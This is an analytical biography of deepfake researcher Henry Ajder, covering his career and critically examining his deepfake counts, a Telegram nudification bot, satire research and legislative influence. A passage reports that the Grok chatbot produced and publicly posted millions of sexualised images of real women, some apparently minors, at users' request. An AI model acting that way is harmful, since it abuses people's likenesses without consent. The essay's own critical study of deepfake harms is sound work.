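# Henry Ajder: career and work on deepfakes and synthetic media

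## From philosophy degrees to deepfake research

Henry Ajder is a British adviser, researcher and broadcaster who works on deepfakes and on generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video. Most accounts of his career mention *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), which counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography. The press reported both numbers within weeks. Ajder justified the report to Angler (2021), in *Henry Ajder*, by saying that no earlier research had mapped deepfakes comprehensively. At the time of the report, he worked at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam start-up that built software to detect deepfakes and later changed its name to Sensity. Since then he has worked for the synthetic media company Metaphysic, presented a BBC radio series and set up a consultancy, Latent Space Advisory.

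There is little information about Ajder's early career, and much of it comes from speaker agencies, which earn money from booking him. The job titles and dates they give don't always match older sources.

### What deepfakes are and where they came from

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. Synthetic media is a wider term for any image, sound, video or text that AI has wholly or partly produced, harmful or not. A shallowfake is a misleading video that relies on ordinary editing or a false context rather than AI.

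The word "deepfake" comes from the discussion site Reddit. As Ajder and colleagues recount, a user called u/deepfakes opened a forum of the same name on 2 November 2017. Its members used deep learning, a kind of AI that learns patterns from large sets of examples, to put the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018, but the face-swapping code went up on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and volunteers kept improving it.

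Matt Groh, a research assistant at the MIT Media Lab, explained the mechanics to Somers in *Deepfakes, explained*, a guide from MIT's business school. The basic part is an autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses a picture of a face into a short numerical code and a decoder that rebuilds a picture from that code. To put Nicolas Cage into a film he was never in, someone trains one autoencoder on pictures of Cage and another on a wide variety of faces, then joins the encoder from the second to the decoder from the first. The encoder can reduce any face in the footage to a code, and the decoder turns that code into a picture of Cage because it was trained only on his face.

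Face-swapping is the best-known deepfake technique. The *Snapshot Paper* (2019), an independent report on the British government's website, also describes face re-enactment, which changes the features of someone's face without swapping it, and face generation, which creates faces of people who don't exist.

People in the field have never agreed on what counts as a deepfake. In December 2019 Ajder told Ignatidou (2019), in *A scientist’s opinion*, that he usually reserved the word for malicious uses of synthetic media and excluded responsible, properly labelled satire. That definition would exclude some of the joke videos on YouTube, though his own report had counted non-pornographic YouTube clips as deepfakes. He conceded that other people used the word differently. He later told TechInformed, in *Evidence that deepfakes will swing vote is still lacking* (2024), that there was no neat, universally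 agreed definition. He said the word had at first referred only to non-consensual deepfake pornography, meaning sexual images or videos that someone makes with AI from a real person's likeness without that person's consent.

### Warwick, Cambridge and the first jobs

Ajder has a BA in philosophy from the University of Warwick and an MPhil, a master's degree, in philosophy from Cambridge. Cambridge Advance Online's *Henry Ajder*, a profile from the university's online-course arm, lists both, as does The Org's *Henry Ajder*, an entry in a directory of company staff. Ajder also named both universities in the 2019 interview. The degrees are about as well established as anything in his early biography, but the dates are a little less certain. TechInformed reports that he finished the master's in 2017, and Cyber Security Speakers' *Henry Ajder*, a booking agency's page, dates his return to study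 to 2016, which is consistent with that.

He has explained at least twice how philosophy led him to deepfakes, with slightly different emphases. In 2019 he told Ignatidou that he had specialised in the philosophy of perception and had always been interested in how people perceive and process information about the world. In that account, AI ethics came later, as the subject of his first job. In *Henry Ajder*, a Jesus College, Cambridge profile from about 2023, he described his studies as having "a focus on AI ethics and perception". He said he wanted to stay in that area but have more direct impact, and that when he saw deepfakes emerging in 2017 he had "a deep conviction that AI-generated media would change the world".

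Both versions can be true, but the earlier one is probably the better guide to what he studied, since he gave it about two years after finishing his master's and before he had a business advising people on AI. The philosophy of perception is relevant to deepfakes because it asks, among other things, when seeing something gives a person good reason to believe it, and a convincing fake video makes that a practical problem.

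His student work is harder to trace. The publication list at Cambridge Advance Online includes no thesis, though the list is short and may well be selective. The oldest item, and the closest to his training in philosophy, is *The ethics of deepfakes aren't always black and white*, a June 2019 article in The Next Web. In it, Ajder acknowledged that pornography, political smears and fake news were a real cause for concern, then discussed positive uses and "greyfakes", his word for morally ambiguous cases.

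The main source for Ajder's jobs in the years around his degrees is Champions Speakers, an agency that takes bookings for him and publishes a dated list of his posts. The list starts with a communications and government policy internship at the polling company Ipsos in 2015, followed by jobs as a consultant and strategy analyst at Freshminds Talent in 2017 and as a researcher on emerging and internet technologies at Nesta, a British innovation foundation, in 2018. Cyber Security Speakers and AI Speakers Agency's *Henry Ajder* name the same three employers with almost the same job titles, but all three accounts appear to be copied from one CV, so their agreement is little extra evidence.

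Ajder told Ignatidou that his career started at Nesta, with research into the ethics of emerging technologies, particularly AI, and a 2021 Advertising Week conference biography also lists the post. The internship and junior analyst's job at Ipsos and Freshminds appear only in the agencies' listings. There is no particular reason to doubt them, since people are unlikely to invent such junior posts, and his later work does not depend on them.

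### Deeptrace

Deeptrace was very new when Ajder arrived. Giorgio Patrini, its chief executive and chief scientist, started it with a co-founder in 2018, late in the year according to Somers. Patrini had a doctorate in machine learning from the Australian National University and had been researching generative models at the University of Amsterdam. In a 2020 interview, Kaptur's *10 questions to a founder*, he called 2018 a tipping point, when tools for faking a face or a voice had become easy enough for non-experts and people were already using them maliciously.

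One of the two things the company sold was a detection service. Customers submitted a video or image, or a link to one, and Deeptrace's software reported whether it had found traces of AI synthesis, with confidence scores. Ajder told Ignatidou that Deeptrace trained a deep-learning network on large sets of deepfakes until it could detect the "digital fingerprints" that the creation tools leave in the pixels. This part of the system examined only the image itself, not metadata or context. Ajder said the company thought of it as "an anti-virus for deepfakes", a comparison that also appears in *Deeptrace (Round 6)*, a short Google News Initiative project page on the company.

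Deeptrace's other product was a monitoring platform for customers who did not know where a fake of them might appear. It watched hundreds of sources, including parts of the dark web, and alerted subscribers when it found suspect material. Deeptrace could then help get the material taken down through legal partners or, if a site refused to cooperate, try to have search engines blacklist it. Patrini told Kaptur that the most worried customers included entertainment companies whose clients were already targets, brands that feared for their reputation or security, and organisations preparing for a new kind of disinformation.

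Patrini acknowledged that no detector could be foolproof, any more than a spam filter could, and that tools nobody had seen before would be the hardest to catch. He was optimistic because a handful of tools produced the vast majority of deepfakes online, so a detector that knew those tools could catch many of them. He gave no accuracy figures in that interview. He also said it was hard to estimate what share of all deepfakes the monitoring system found because no benchmark existed, a difficulty that also affects any attempt to count deepfakes.

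Ajder's job was to study the people who made deepfakes and the tools they used. He told Ignatidou that he headed the company's "stakeholder engagement work" and led its "research mapping and analysis" of deepfakes and other synthetic media. The research supported the company's product. Patrini argued that a security company has to know who its adversaries are, how they make money and how their fakes spread. The research also brought publicity. Croft's Fortune article *From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket* (2019) quoted Ajder, the report's lead author, as warning that truly indistinguishable deepfakes were coming and that "at the moment we are not prepared for them".

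BBC News' *Deepfake videos 'double in nine months'* pointed out that a company selling protection against deepfakes gains when people worry about them. It also quoted Katja Bego, a researcher at Ajder's former employer Nesta, who doubted that detection was the right approach, since a viral video can reach millions before software flags it. Ajder's own comments to the BBC don't read much like a sales pitch, though, because he spoke about women who had no company behind them and so were not the customers Patrini described. He complained that the debate was all about politics, fraud and near-term threats, while deepfake pornography was already harming a lot of women.

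By October 2020 Deeptrace had become Sensity. *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020) gives both names, and Ajder is again the first author. Later biographies tend to use the new name for the whole period and to call Sensity the world's first deepfake detection company. Patrini similarly told Kaptur that Sensity was first to bring a solution to market. These claims may be right, but they come from the company's founder and from profiles of a former employee. In 2019 the BBC and Fortune simply called Deeptrace a cybersecurity company.

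### Timeline, titles and dates

| Date | Step | Source of the date | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Intern at Ipsos | Champions Speakers | Other agencies only |
| 2016 to 2017 | MPhil at Cambridge | Cyber Security Speakers for the start, TechInformed for the end | Cambridge Advance Online lists the degree |
| 2017 | Analyst at Freshminds Talent | Champions Speakers | Other agencies only |
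| 2018 | Researcher at Nesta | Champions Speakers | Ajder named the employer in 2019 |
| 2019 | Joins Deeptrace | Champions Speakers | First author of its September 2019 report |
| September 2020 | Founds Latent Space Advisory | The Org | Champions Speakers also has 2020 |
| 2021 | Head of policy and partnerships at Metaphysic | Champions Speakers | Advertising Week has the same post |
| 2022 | BBC series | Cambridge Advance Online | Champions Speakers has 2021 |
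| 2023 | Research associate at Jesus College, Cambridge | Champions Speakers | The college confirms the post |

The disagreement over the BBC series is small, but it is a reason to treat the other years the agency gives as approximate, and several of them have no second source.

Sources disagree about Ajder's title at Deeptrace more than about any other detail. In October 2019 BBC News called him head of research analysis. Two months later Ignatidou gave his title as "Head of Communications and Research Analysis", which Ajder also used in his answers. Somers called him head of threat intelligence in an undated article that mentions the coronavirus pandemic and still calls the company Deeptrace, which places it in 2020. Later sources shorten or combine these titles. Jesus College, Cambridge lists "Head of Research", and Champions Speakers lists "Head of Research & Threat Intelligence", which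 it dates to 2019.

The interview with Ignatidou is the best source for Ajder's 2019 title, because he held the job at the time and was speaking for himself. The BBC probably gave the same title without its first half. Most likely, his title changed in 2020, as the company began to describe its work as threat intelligence, and the agency later merged the two titles. Neither company report states his position, so this is a guess. "Head of Research" is fair if it means research on who makes deepfakes and how, but it could mislead readers into thinking he ran the technical work on detection, when Patrini was the chief scientist. It also leaves out communications, which was half of his title in 2019.

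The sources also differ on when he started in the field. Jesus College dates his research on deepfakes and generative AI from 2017, in his profile and in *AI, cybersecurity, and ethics*, the announcement of his election there. Cambridge Advance Online and Riva Media's *Henry Ajder Ai keynote speaker* give 2018. TechInformed reported in 2024 that he claimed close to eight years of mapping deepfakes and AI-generated content, which would put his start in 2016, before the Reddit forum existed.

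Ajder says he noticed deepfakes in 2017. He would have had little time to research them that year, since the forum opened only in November and, if the agency's dates are right, he was working at Freshminds. The later date fits better with his paid work on AI, which he says began at Nesta. The first dated publication on deepfakes in his Cambridge list is the June 2019 article, which is the safest starting point for his published work on the subject.

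It is equally unclear when he left the company. AI Speakers Agency says he worked there for two years, which would run into 2021 if he started at any point in 2019. But The Org says he founded Latent Space Advisory in September 2020, a month before Sensity published a report with his name first. The agency may have rounded up, or he may have run the consultancy alongside the job for a while. The October 2020 report is the best evidence of how late he worked for Sensity, though it could have come out after he left.

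## Measuring deepfakes at Deeptrace and Sensity, 2019 and 2020

Ajder tried to measure deepfakes in his two reports for the company. *The State of Deepfakes*, published in September 2019, counted videos on public websites. *Automating Image Abuse*, published in October 2020, studied a single tool on the messaging app Telegram that made fake nude pictures of women. American senators were still quoting the 2019 report's best-known figure in 2026, often without naming the report.

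### How the 2019 count worked

Ajder and colleagues collected their data between 1 June and 31 July 2019. They found websites devoted to deepfake pornography through Google searches and links on deepfake forums. On the five largest sites whose content was clearly AI-made, they used a scraper, a program that extracts data from web pages, to list every video. On the ten mainstream pornography sites with the most traffic, they typed "deepfake" into each site's search box and recorded the number of videos returned. One site had blocked the word, so they searched it by hand.

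That approach would not work on YouTube, where a search for "deepfake" also returns videos about deepfakes, so the team counted only videos from channels that published mostly or only deepfakes. Vimeo, Dailymotion and LiveLeak hosted far fewer deepfakes, so a keyword search was enough there. The researchers checked each of these non-pornographic videos by hand, but they don't describe doing the same for the search results on mainstream pornography sites.

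Of the 14,678 videos, dedicated deepfake sites hosted 13,254 and mainstream pornography sites hosted 802. These 14,056 pornographic videos made up 95.8% of the total, which rounds to the published 96%. The remaining 622 videos were not pornographic.

The growth figure is less precise. Deeptrace had counted 7,964 videos in December 2018, and the report calls the increase since then "almost 100%", though it was 84%. At that pace the number would double about every eight months, so the wording is an exaggeration but not an absurd one. A bigger problem is that the appendix covers only the 2019 collection, so readers can't tell whether Deeptrace searched the same sites in the same way for the December count. Patrini's foreword describes the new count as the company's most comprehensive so far, which suggests that some of the growth came from a more thorough search.

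The report also gives a combined total of 134,364,438 views for four of the five largest dedicated sites. The fifth did not show view counts. The total comes from the sites' own counters and does not show how many different people watched.

### How far to trust the 96%

Two of the dedicated sites carried some videos that may have been made without AI. The sites didn't indicate which ones, and one kept part of its content behind a paywall, so the team included everything on both in its total. It excluded the two sites from its analysis of who appeared in the videos, and didn't report how many videos this affected.

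This could make the total very wrong, but it hardly affects the percentage. Someone would have to remove about 8,500 pornographic videos, more than half of the total, to bring the pornographic share below 90%. Missing YouTube clips affect the percentage much more. If the team had overlooked 940 non-pornographic deepfakes, the true share would be 90%, and if they had overlooked about 2,900, it would be 80%. Since they counted only specialist YouTube channels, they would have missed any deepfake that an ordinary channel posted among its other videos. Nobody knows how many of those there were in 2019. It's safe to conclude that most of the deepfake videos a determined searcher could find were pornographic, but the exact percentage is less certain than people usually assume.

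All the sources were also in English. Patrini acknowledges this in his foreword and notes that web users in China and South Korea contributed a lot to making and using the tools. Sites in Chinese or Korean would have added to the total, though there's no way to know how they would have affected the percentage. The appendix does not mention removing duplicates, so a video on three sites may have been counted three times.

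The data on who appeared in the videos covers only the five large pornography sites and 14 YouTube channels, a narrower base than the total. The team extracted names from page code and video titles, then looked them up in Wikidata, a public database of facts about notable people, to get each person's gender, nationality and profession. On the pornography sites, every identified person was a woman, 99% worked in entertainment and a quarter were South Korean, mostly K-pop singers. On YouTube, 61% were men and 12% were politicians.

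Wikidata favours famous people by design. A student or an office worker has no entry, and someone who makes a fake of an ex-partner has little reason to put her full name in the title or to post it on a site for celebrity fakes. The 99% therefore describes only women notable enough to be in Wikidata. Ajder and colleagues wrote that deepfake pornography had already harmed private individuals as well as celebrities, but their method could not count those private individuals. Their statement that deepfake pornography "exclusively" targets women also goes further than a sample of five sites allows, although nothing in their data contradicts it.

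The foreword to *The State of Deepfakes* describes 96% of the deepfake videos as non-consensual pornography, but Deeptrace didn't check consent for each video. For videos of famous actresses and singers, it is reasonable to assume that the women hadn't consented.

The report also identified 20 forums and communities for making deepfakes. The 13 that disclosed their membership had a combined 95,791 members, though some people presumably belonged to several. Online businesses sold custom videos for as little as $2.99. One case study covered an app that produced fake nudes of women. Its creators took it offline within days of its launch in June 2019, after press coverage overwhelmed their servers, but other people kept repackaging and distributing the software.

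### Gabon and Malaysia

The report's two main political cases probably did not involve deepfakes. By late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of public view for months. The government then released a video of him giving the traditional New Year's address, in which he looked odd. Many people on social media, including the politician Bruno Moubamba, called it a deepfake and took it as proof that the government was hiding his illness or death. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video's strange appearance as a sign that something was wrong with the president. Forensic analysts later found no evidence of manipulation. The government said that Bongo had suffered a severe stroke, and he later appeared in public again.

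In Malaysia, a sex tape emerged in June 2019 that allegedly showed the economic affairs minister, Azmin Ali, with a rival minister's male aide. Sex between men is illegal in Malaysia. The aide said the tape was real, and the authorities arrested him. Ali and his supporters, including the prime minister, called it a deepfake meant to destroy his career. International experts found no sign of manipulation in this case either.

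Deeptrace gave technical advice on both cases. Ajder and colleagues introduce them as cases where "deepfakes have played a significant role", but in their conclusions they say that awareness of deepfakes alone is destabilising politics. The conclusion fits the evidence better. Even if nobody makes a fake, people who know that convincing fakes exist can dismiss a video that is probably genuine, and an accused person can do the same.

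The video may have been an excuse for the coup more than a cause, because Gabon's president had vanished for months and people already distrusted the government. Failing to find manipulation also does not prove that a video is authentic.

A shallowfake of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, did clearer damage. In May 2019 someone slowed down footage of her so that she seemed to slur her words, and the clip had drawn more than 6.3 million views on Twitter by the end of July. The evidence on fraud was also thin. An insurer said criminals had cloned a chief executive's voice to steal $243,000 from a British energy firm, but no one released a recording, and according to the report, nobody had given concrete evidence of synthetic audio in such cases.

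### The Telegram report

*Automating Image Abuse* covered people whom the 2019 method could not reach. It examined a bot, an automated account on Telegram, that turned photographs of clothed women into realistic fake nudes. The bot was free and required no technical skill. Ajder and colleagues found that by the end of July 2020, users had publicly shared 104,852 of these images in two channels linked to the bot.

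The report's summary gives that number as "approximately 104,852 women". The body gives it as a count of photos and treats it as an estimate of how many people users had targeted. The number of women could be lower than the number of images, because one user might upload five pictures of the same woman or two users might post the same picture. But many users must have kept their results private or sent them to friends, and the women in those images aren't in the count. The report describes the true number of victims as probably much higher, which may be right but can't be confirmed from the public images.

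According to the 2019 report, each of the ten most frequently targeted women appeared in more than 100 videos, so for celebrities the number of videos can far exceed the number of people targeted. Private individuals probably appear in fewer videos each, since fewer people have a reason to target them.

The other widely quoted finding, that 70% of targets were private individuals, comes from a poll in the bot's main channel. Someone posted it in July 2019, less than two weeks after the bot launched, and it was still open when Sensity investigated. About 70% of the users who answered said they wanted to target private individuals, and 16% said celebrities. These are shares of respondents, although the report's summary presents the 70% as a share of targets. A user who processed hundreds of pictures of actresses would have counted the same as one who tried the bot once on a colleague.

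The respondents were also self-selected and had reasons to joke or lie. The report gives no number of votes for this question. A separate poll on location drew more than 7,200 votes, equal to about 16% of the channel's eventual 45,615 members, and 70% of those voters put themselves in Russia or other former Soviet countries. The poll still shows that a large group of users was willing to tell other users that they were there to make fake nudes of women who were not celebrities. The team's own look at the shared images supported this. Most seemed to come from social media pages or private messages, though the report has no tally. A limited number appeared to show minors.

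Ajder and colleagues contrasted this with their earlier finding about celebrities. They explained that making face-swapped videos still took programming skill and a powerful computer, while using the bot took neither. That is a good explanation, but some of the contrast must come from the methods, because the 2019 study identified people through a database of famous people and the 2020 study asked users about their intentions.

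The 2020 report also has inconsistencies and gaps in its figures. It gives the membership of the bot's channels as 101,080 in the summary and 103,585 in the body. It says the number of shared images grew by 198% in three months, but prints monthly figures for only one of the two channels, where the number rose by 62% between April and July. Its account of the 2019 app changes roughly 95,000 active users to 95,000 downloads. These problems don't undermine the main finding, that one free tool had produced abuse on a large scale, but the figures are less precise than they look.

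Sensity passed its evidence to Telegram, the Russian social network VK and law enforcement, but had not heard back from either company when it published its findings. In an update to their online summary, Ajder and colleagues reported that Italy's data protection authority had opened an investigation into Telegram after the disclosure. Of the official actions linked to Ajder's research, this investigation has the most direct connection, although this account comes from the researchers themselves.

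### Did the research shape legislation?

Ajder's biographies make a much larger claim. The World Economic Forum's profile says his research has shaped AI legislation around the world, "including in the UK, the US, and India". Champions Speakers credits the 2019 report in particular with influencing international legislation, and The Speakers Agency's *Henry Ajder keynote speaker on AI* says his work has "directly shaped" it, but none of the three names a law.

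The best support is in the United States. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or distribute them. *The DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, Durbin and Graham's one-page case for the bill, cited an unnamed "2019 study" for the figure of 96%. The same sentence is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Applauds Senate Passage Of His Bipartisan Bill*, and the Office of Senator Dick Durbin (2025) used it again for a later amendment. Judging by the year and the number, the study is almost certainly Deeptrace's. The figure came up again when the Senate passed a new version in January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Deepfake Lawsuit Rights Strengthened as US Senate Passes Durbin's 'DEFIANCE Act'*.

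Ajder's research reached the people drafting federal legislation, but they used it alongside other evidence, including fake images of Taylor Swift from January 2024 and another researcher's finding that the number of pornographic deepfake videos had grown ninefold since 2019. The bill would probably look the same without the 96% figure. It isn't law, and CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported in November that it had stalled in the House.

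Politicians repeated the number without its context. A press release from the office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the bill's House sponsor, presented it as the share of deepfake videos now circulating online. At a U.S. House hearing, a speaker said "a company that studies deepfakes" had found that more than 90% of deepfake images are pornographic. If the company was Deeptrace, it had counted videos, not images.

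State law offers less support. California created a right to sue over deepfake pornography in 2019, the year of the Deeptrace report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 621* (2025) records that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the 2019 bill and that the growing problem of celebrity deepfakes was part of the reason for it.

In Britain, the timing is evidence against a strong version of the claim. The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, traces its work on intimate images to a report it published in November 2018, before either of Deeptrace's counts. The Ministry of Justice commissioned the full review in 2019. According to the Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, the review led to new offences in the Online Safety Act 2023 of sharing, or threatening to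 share, intimate images. The recommendations behind those offences covered deepfakes.

Neither that page nor the Law Commission's *Reforms to laws around intimate image abuse proposed to better protect victims* (2021) mentions Ajder or Deeptrace. The Commission did say that the vast majority of deepfakes are pornographic, according to SCL's *Law Commission consults on reforms to laws around intimate image abuse* (2021), and it may well have had the Deeptrace count in mind. The Independent cited the 96% figure alongside the Commission's proposals. The Commission's final report, *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), pointed to a single website for making fake nudes that had received 38 million hits in eight months of 2021.

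Parliament later considered a separate offence of creating a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent. In the Lords debate on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, as published on Parallel Parliament, the minister said the government's decision came from a manifesto commitment and from discussions with peers and others.

The biographies mention no Indian bill, committee or minister to check. "Informed the debate" fairly describes the American evidence and is plausible for Britain. The biographies don't identify a legislator or official who changed a provision because of the research, which "directly shaped" would require.

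### The old counts and Grok

*Deepfakes and consent*, a 2026 legal blog post from Queen Mary University of London, still cites Deeptrace's 96% figure as evidence of what deepfakes are used for. By then the problem had grown much larger. Around the new year, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gave two estimates of the number of these images, one from the New York Times and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online hate and disinformation.

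| Source of the number | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajder and colleagues, 2019 | June and July 2019 | Deepfake videos on public websites | 14,678 |
| Ajder and colleagues, 2020 | Up to the end of July 2020 | Fake nude images in two Telegram channels | 104,852 |
| New York Times, in Conger and colleagues | 31 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 | Sexualised images of women from Grok | At least 1.8 million |
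| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in Conger and colleagues | 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 | Sexualised images of men, women or children from Grok | About 3 million |

The New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduced the Center's table, which counted 12,995 of the sample as sexualised. Scaling that 65% to about 4.6 million images gives 3,002,712. Because the sample is so large, the sampling error is under one percentage point, or roughly 30,000 images either way. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it comes from only 101 images in the sample.

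In these studies, every image came from one account, so researchers knew the total and could sample from the whole set. Ajder's team had no known total in 2019.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* put the rate at 190 sexualized images a minute. At that rate, Grok would have passed the 2019 total in under an hour and a half and the Telegram total in about nine hours. The Telegram comparison is better because both figures count still images, but the Grok estimates include much milder material. The Center counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualized, while the Telegram bot made nudes. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of a separate sample of over 20,000 Grok images contained people in minimal attire.

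The Center also did not test for consent. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless calls all 3 million images non-consensual. Many of them surely were, but some users may have asked for pictures of themselves or of invented people.

Conger and colleagues cite a figure from academic researchers that is more comparable to the 2019 count. One of the largest forums for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023, more than three times the number Deeptrace had found on all dedicated sites combined. Those videos depicted 3,800 people, an average of about 11 videos per person. Neither Grok estimate includes the number of people depicted.

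## Satire research, Metaphysic and the BBC series, 2021 and 2022

Ajder's two company reports were mostly about sexual abuse and covered the non-pornographic videos in the 2019 count in much less detail. His next large research project dealt with deepfakes in jokes, political satire, art and documentary film.

### How "Just Joking!" came about

*Just Joking! Deepfakes, Satire and the Politics of Synthetic Media* came out in December 2021. It grew out of seven online talks in 2020 organised by the Co-Creation Studio at MIT's Open Documentary Lab and WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people use video and technology. WITNESS's web page for the talks, *Deepfakery*, included a call for someone to write a research report on the questions they had raised.

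Ajder led the research and wrote the report with Joshua Glick, according to WITNESS's *Deepfakes and Satire Report Released*. Glick taught film and media studies at Hendrix College and was a fellow at the MIT lab, according to MIT Open Documentary Lab's *Just Joking! Deepfakes, Satire, Gaslighting and the Politics of Synthetic Media*. Sam Gregory of WITNESS and Katerina Cizek of the Co-Creation Studio produced the report.

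Ajder's role at MIT was probably smaller than his biographies suggest. He led the research for a single report, and WITNESS was an equal partner in it. Champions Speakers, however, lists him as a lead researcher at the university in 2021, and Jesus College, Cambridge credits him with leading an MIT research programme named after the report. He also had another employer in 2021, when the Double Exposure festival advertised a preview of the findings and listed him as head of policy and partnerships at Metaphysic.

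### The cases

Ajder and Glick analysed more than 70 recent deepfakes. When WITNESS announced the report, it described some of them as satire, art or activism, such as videos that mocked authoritarian leaders or showed dead victims of injustice demanding action. In others, it said, people used comedy as "both a sword and a shield", to glorify the powerful or attack marginalised groups and then avoid blame.

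*Deepfake Tools of the Trade* (Ajder and Glick, 2021), an excerpt from the report, also grouped cases by how people made them and what they were for. It began with memes from phone apps and more polished videos by skilled enthusiasts, then covered art and documentaries. It discussed how to design such tools when covering the apps, and labelling when covering the art.

The 70 cases are a collection of examples, not a sample, so they can't show how common satire is compared with abuse. Several of the artists and film-makers in the excerpt had spoken at the 2020 talks. A collection like this is fine for a report meant to identify the difficult questions, but it is a very different kind of research from the 2019 count.

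Two of the cases involve cloned voices. On the website NotJordanPeterson, anyone could type a sentence and hear it in an AI copy of the voice of Jordan Peterson, a Canadian psychologist. Peterson threatened to sue, and the owners quickly gave in. Ajder and Glick found it a little ironic that a champion of free speech had reacted so strongly, but they agreed that a tool with almost no limits on what users could make him say raised ethical questions about its design.

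The rapper Jay-Z sent a copyright takedown notice over YouTube videos in which a creator called Vocal Synthesis had made his cloned voice recite Shakespeare and sing Billy Joel. Google eventually rejected it. Ajder and Glick worried that other people could use copyright complaints to suppress parody. YouTube's automated system is poor at recognising fair use, and many creators can't afford to fight in court. Unlike Peterson's complaint, which supports restricting the tools, Jay-Z's shows how a famous person might use the law against harmless work.

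The excerpt also compares two artists who disagree about labelling deepfakes. Stephanie Lepp's *Deep Reckonings* shows synthetic versions of powerful men, including the US Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh, facing up to their words and actions. Lepp added watermarks, and disclaimers at the beginning and end, because she believes that people can know a video is fake and still find it moving. In *Spectre*, which Bill Posters made with Daniel Howe, deepfaked celebrities and technology entrepreneurs boast about using people's data to manipulate them. Posters prefers to leave out introductory text because he thinks it weakens the videos.

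Ajder and Glick didn't take a side. They wrote that an obvious label might spoil the satire, and that a subtle one might mislead viewers or the moderators who decide what stays online. They called for more research on the risks and benefits of labels. Neither artist's view is based on a test with viewers, at least in Ajder and Glick's account.

Lepp's watermarks have a practical advantage, though, because anyone who reposts a short clip can cut off a disclaimer at the start, while a mark on the picture is harder to remove. The DeepTomCruise videos, which showed a fake Tom Cruise playing golf and doing a magic trick, appeared on a TikTok account whose name indicated that they were deepfakes. Some viewers still believed they were real once they circulated more widely.

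The documentary cases concern consent as well as labelling. For *Welcome to Chechnya*, David France needed to hide the identities of 23 LGBTQ+ people facing persecution. Activists in New York agreed to lend their faces. The crew photographed each activist with nine cameras and used deep learning to match those faces to the people in the film. France had considered blurring the faces or putting them in shadow, but synthetic faces let viewers see people's expressions. A faint halo around each head reminded viewers that the face had been changed.

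By contrast, Morgan Neville's *Roadrunner*, a film about the late chef Anthony Bourdain, used a synthetic version of Bourdain's voice to read out a despairing email and gave viewers no sign that it was synthetic. Neville said Bourdain's estate had consented through his widow, Ottavia Busia, but she publicly denied it.

### Consent, labels and satire as an excuse

The report ends with questions, and its Spanish summary, WITNESS and Co-Creation Studio's *¡Es broma! Deepfakes, sátira y las políticas de los medios artificiales* (2021), lists 21 of them in five groups. The questions on consent include whether anyone needs permission to make a deepfake of a person in power, whether the realism of deepfakes calls for consent where ordinary impressions don't, and whether a person can meaningfully agree to let someone else use their image without restriction.

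The questions about labelling are whether creators should have to label every deepfake, who would enforce that, and how toolmakers, creators and platforms should share the responsibility. Another question is whether platforms and lawmakers should treat crude fakes that fool only some viewers the same way as fakes made to deceive.

The title refers to the excuse of someone who circulates a damaging video and, after the harm is done, says it was only a joke. Ajder and Glick leave open whether there are practical ways to tell satire from malice disguised as humour. The law may not help much if it simply exempts satire. They cite a California law that bans political deepfakes shortly before an election unless they carry a disclaimer or are clearly satire or parody, so much depends on what counts as clearly satire or parody.

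WITNESS's *Submission to Call for Contributions* (2025), written with the Co-Creation Studio and an association of archive producers for a UN committee, has since given a partial answer. It argues that consent should be the rule, and that exceptions such as political satire should depend on the power relations involved, who the subject is and what the creator intended. An outsider can usually judge the first two. Intent is much harder to judge, because anyone using satire as an excuse will lie about it. The test therefore works well for a video mocking a president, but badly for one in which a powerful person's supporters mock a little-known activist and say they meant no harm.

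The producers became more worried after OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025. In *How Sora 2 Mainstreams the Collapse Between Irony and Information*, anlen and Cizek recalled that "Just Joking!" had warned that automated moderation could remove satire. They argued that satire also needs an audience that knows what is real, and that realistic AI video was destroying this shared knowledge. Their main example was a real video from March 2025 of someone in a Pikachu costume running from riot police in Turkey. AI versions followed immediately, some with Batman and the Joker.

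They say people quickly identified those fakes, so the example only weakly supports their claim that Sora 2 had caused an "epistemological crisis". Gregory gives better evidence in *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing*. In one recent case, people who shared a video of an invented protester confessing to violence believed it was real, even though it carried AI labels. In a third of the cases WITNESS had recently handled, someone had dismissed real material as AI-made. People bring these cases to a specialist team, so the proportion online is probably much lower. Gregory wants stronger legal protection for people's likenesses that requires consent for commercial use and leaves room for satire and parody.

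### Metaphysic and Synthetic Futures

Metaphysic (2021) introduced itself on 22 June 2021 as a company that built AI software for creators. Two days later, Douglas (2021), in *Deepfake Tom Cruise creator launches production house creating hyperreal content*, identified Chris Ume as a co-founder. Ume and Miles Fisher, a professional Cruise impersonator, had made the DeepTomCruise videos, which went viral early that year. Because they made the videos some months before Metaphysic introduced itself, Jesus College is imprecise in calling Metaphysic the company behind them.

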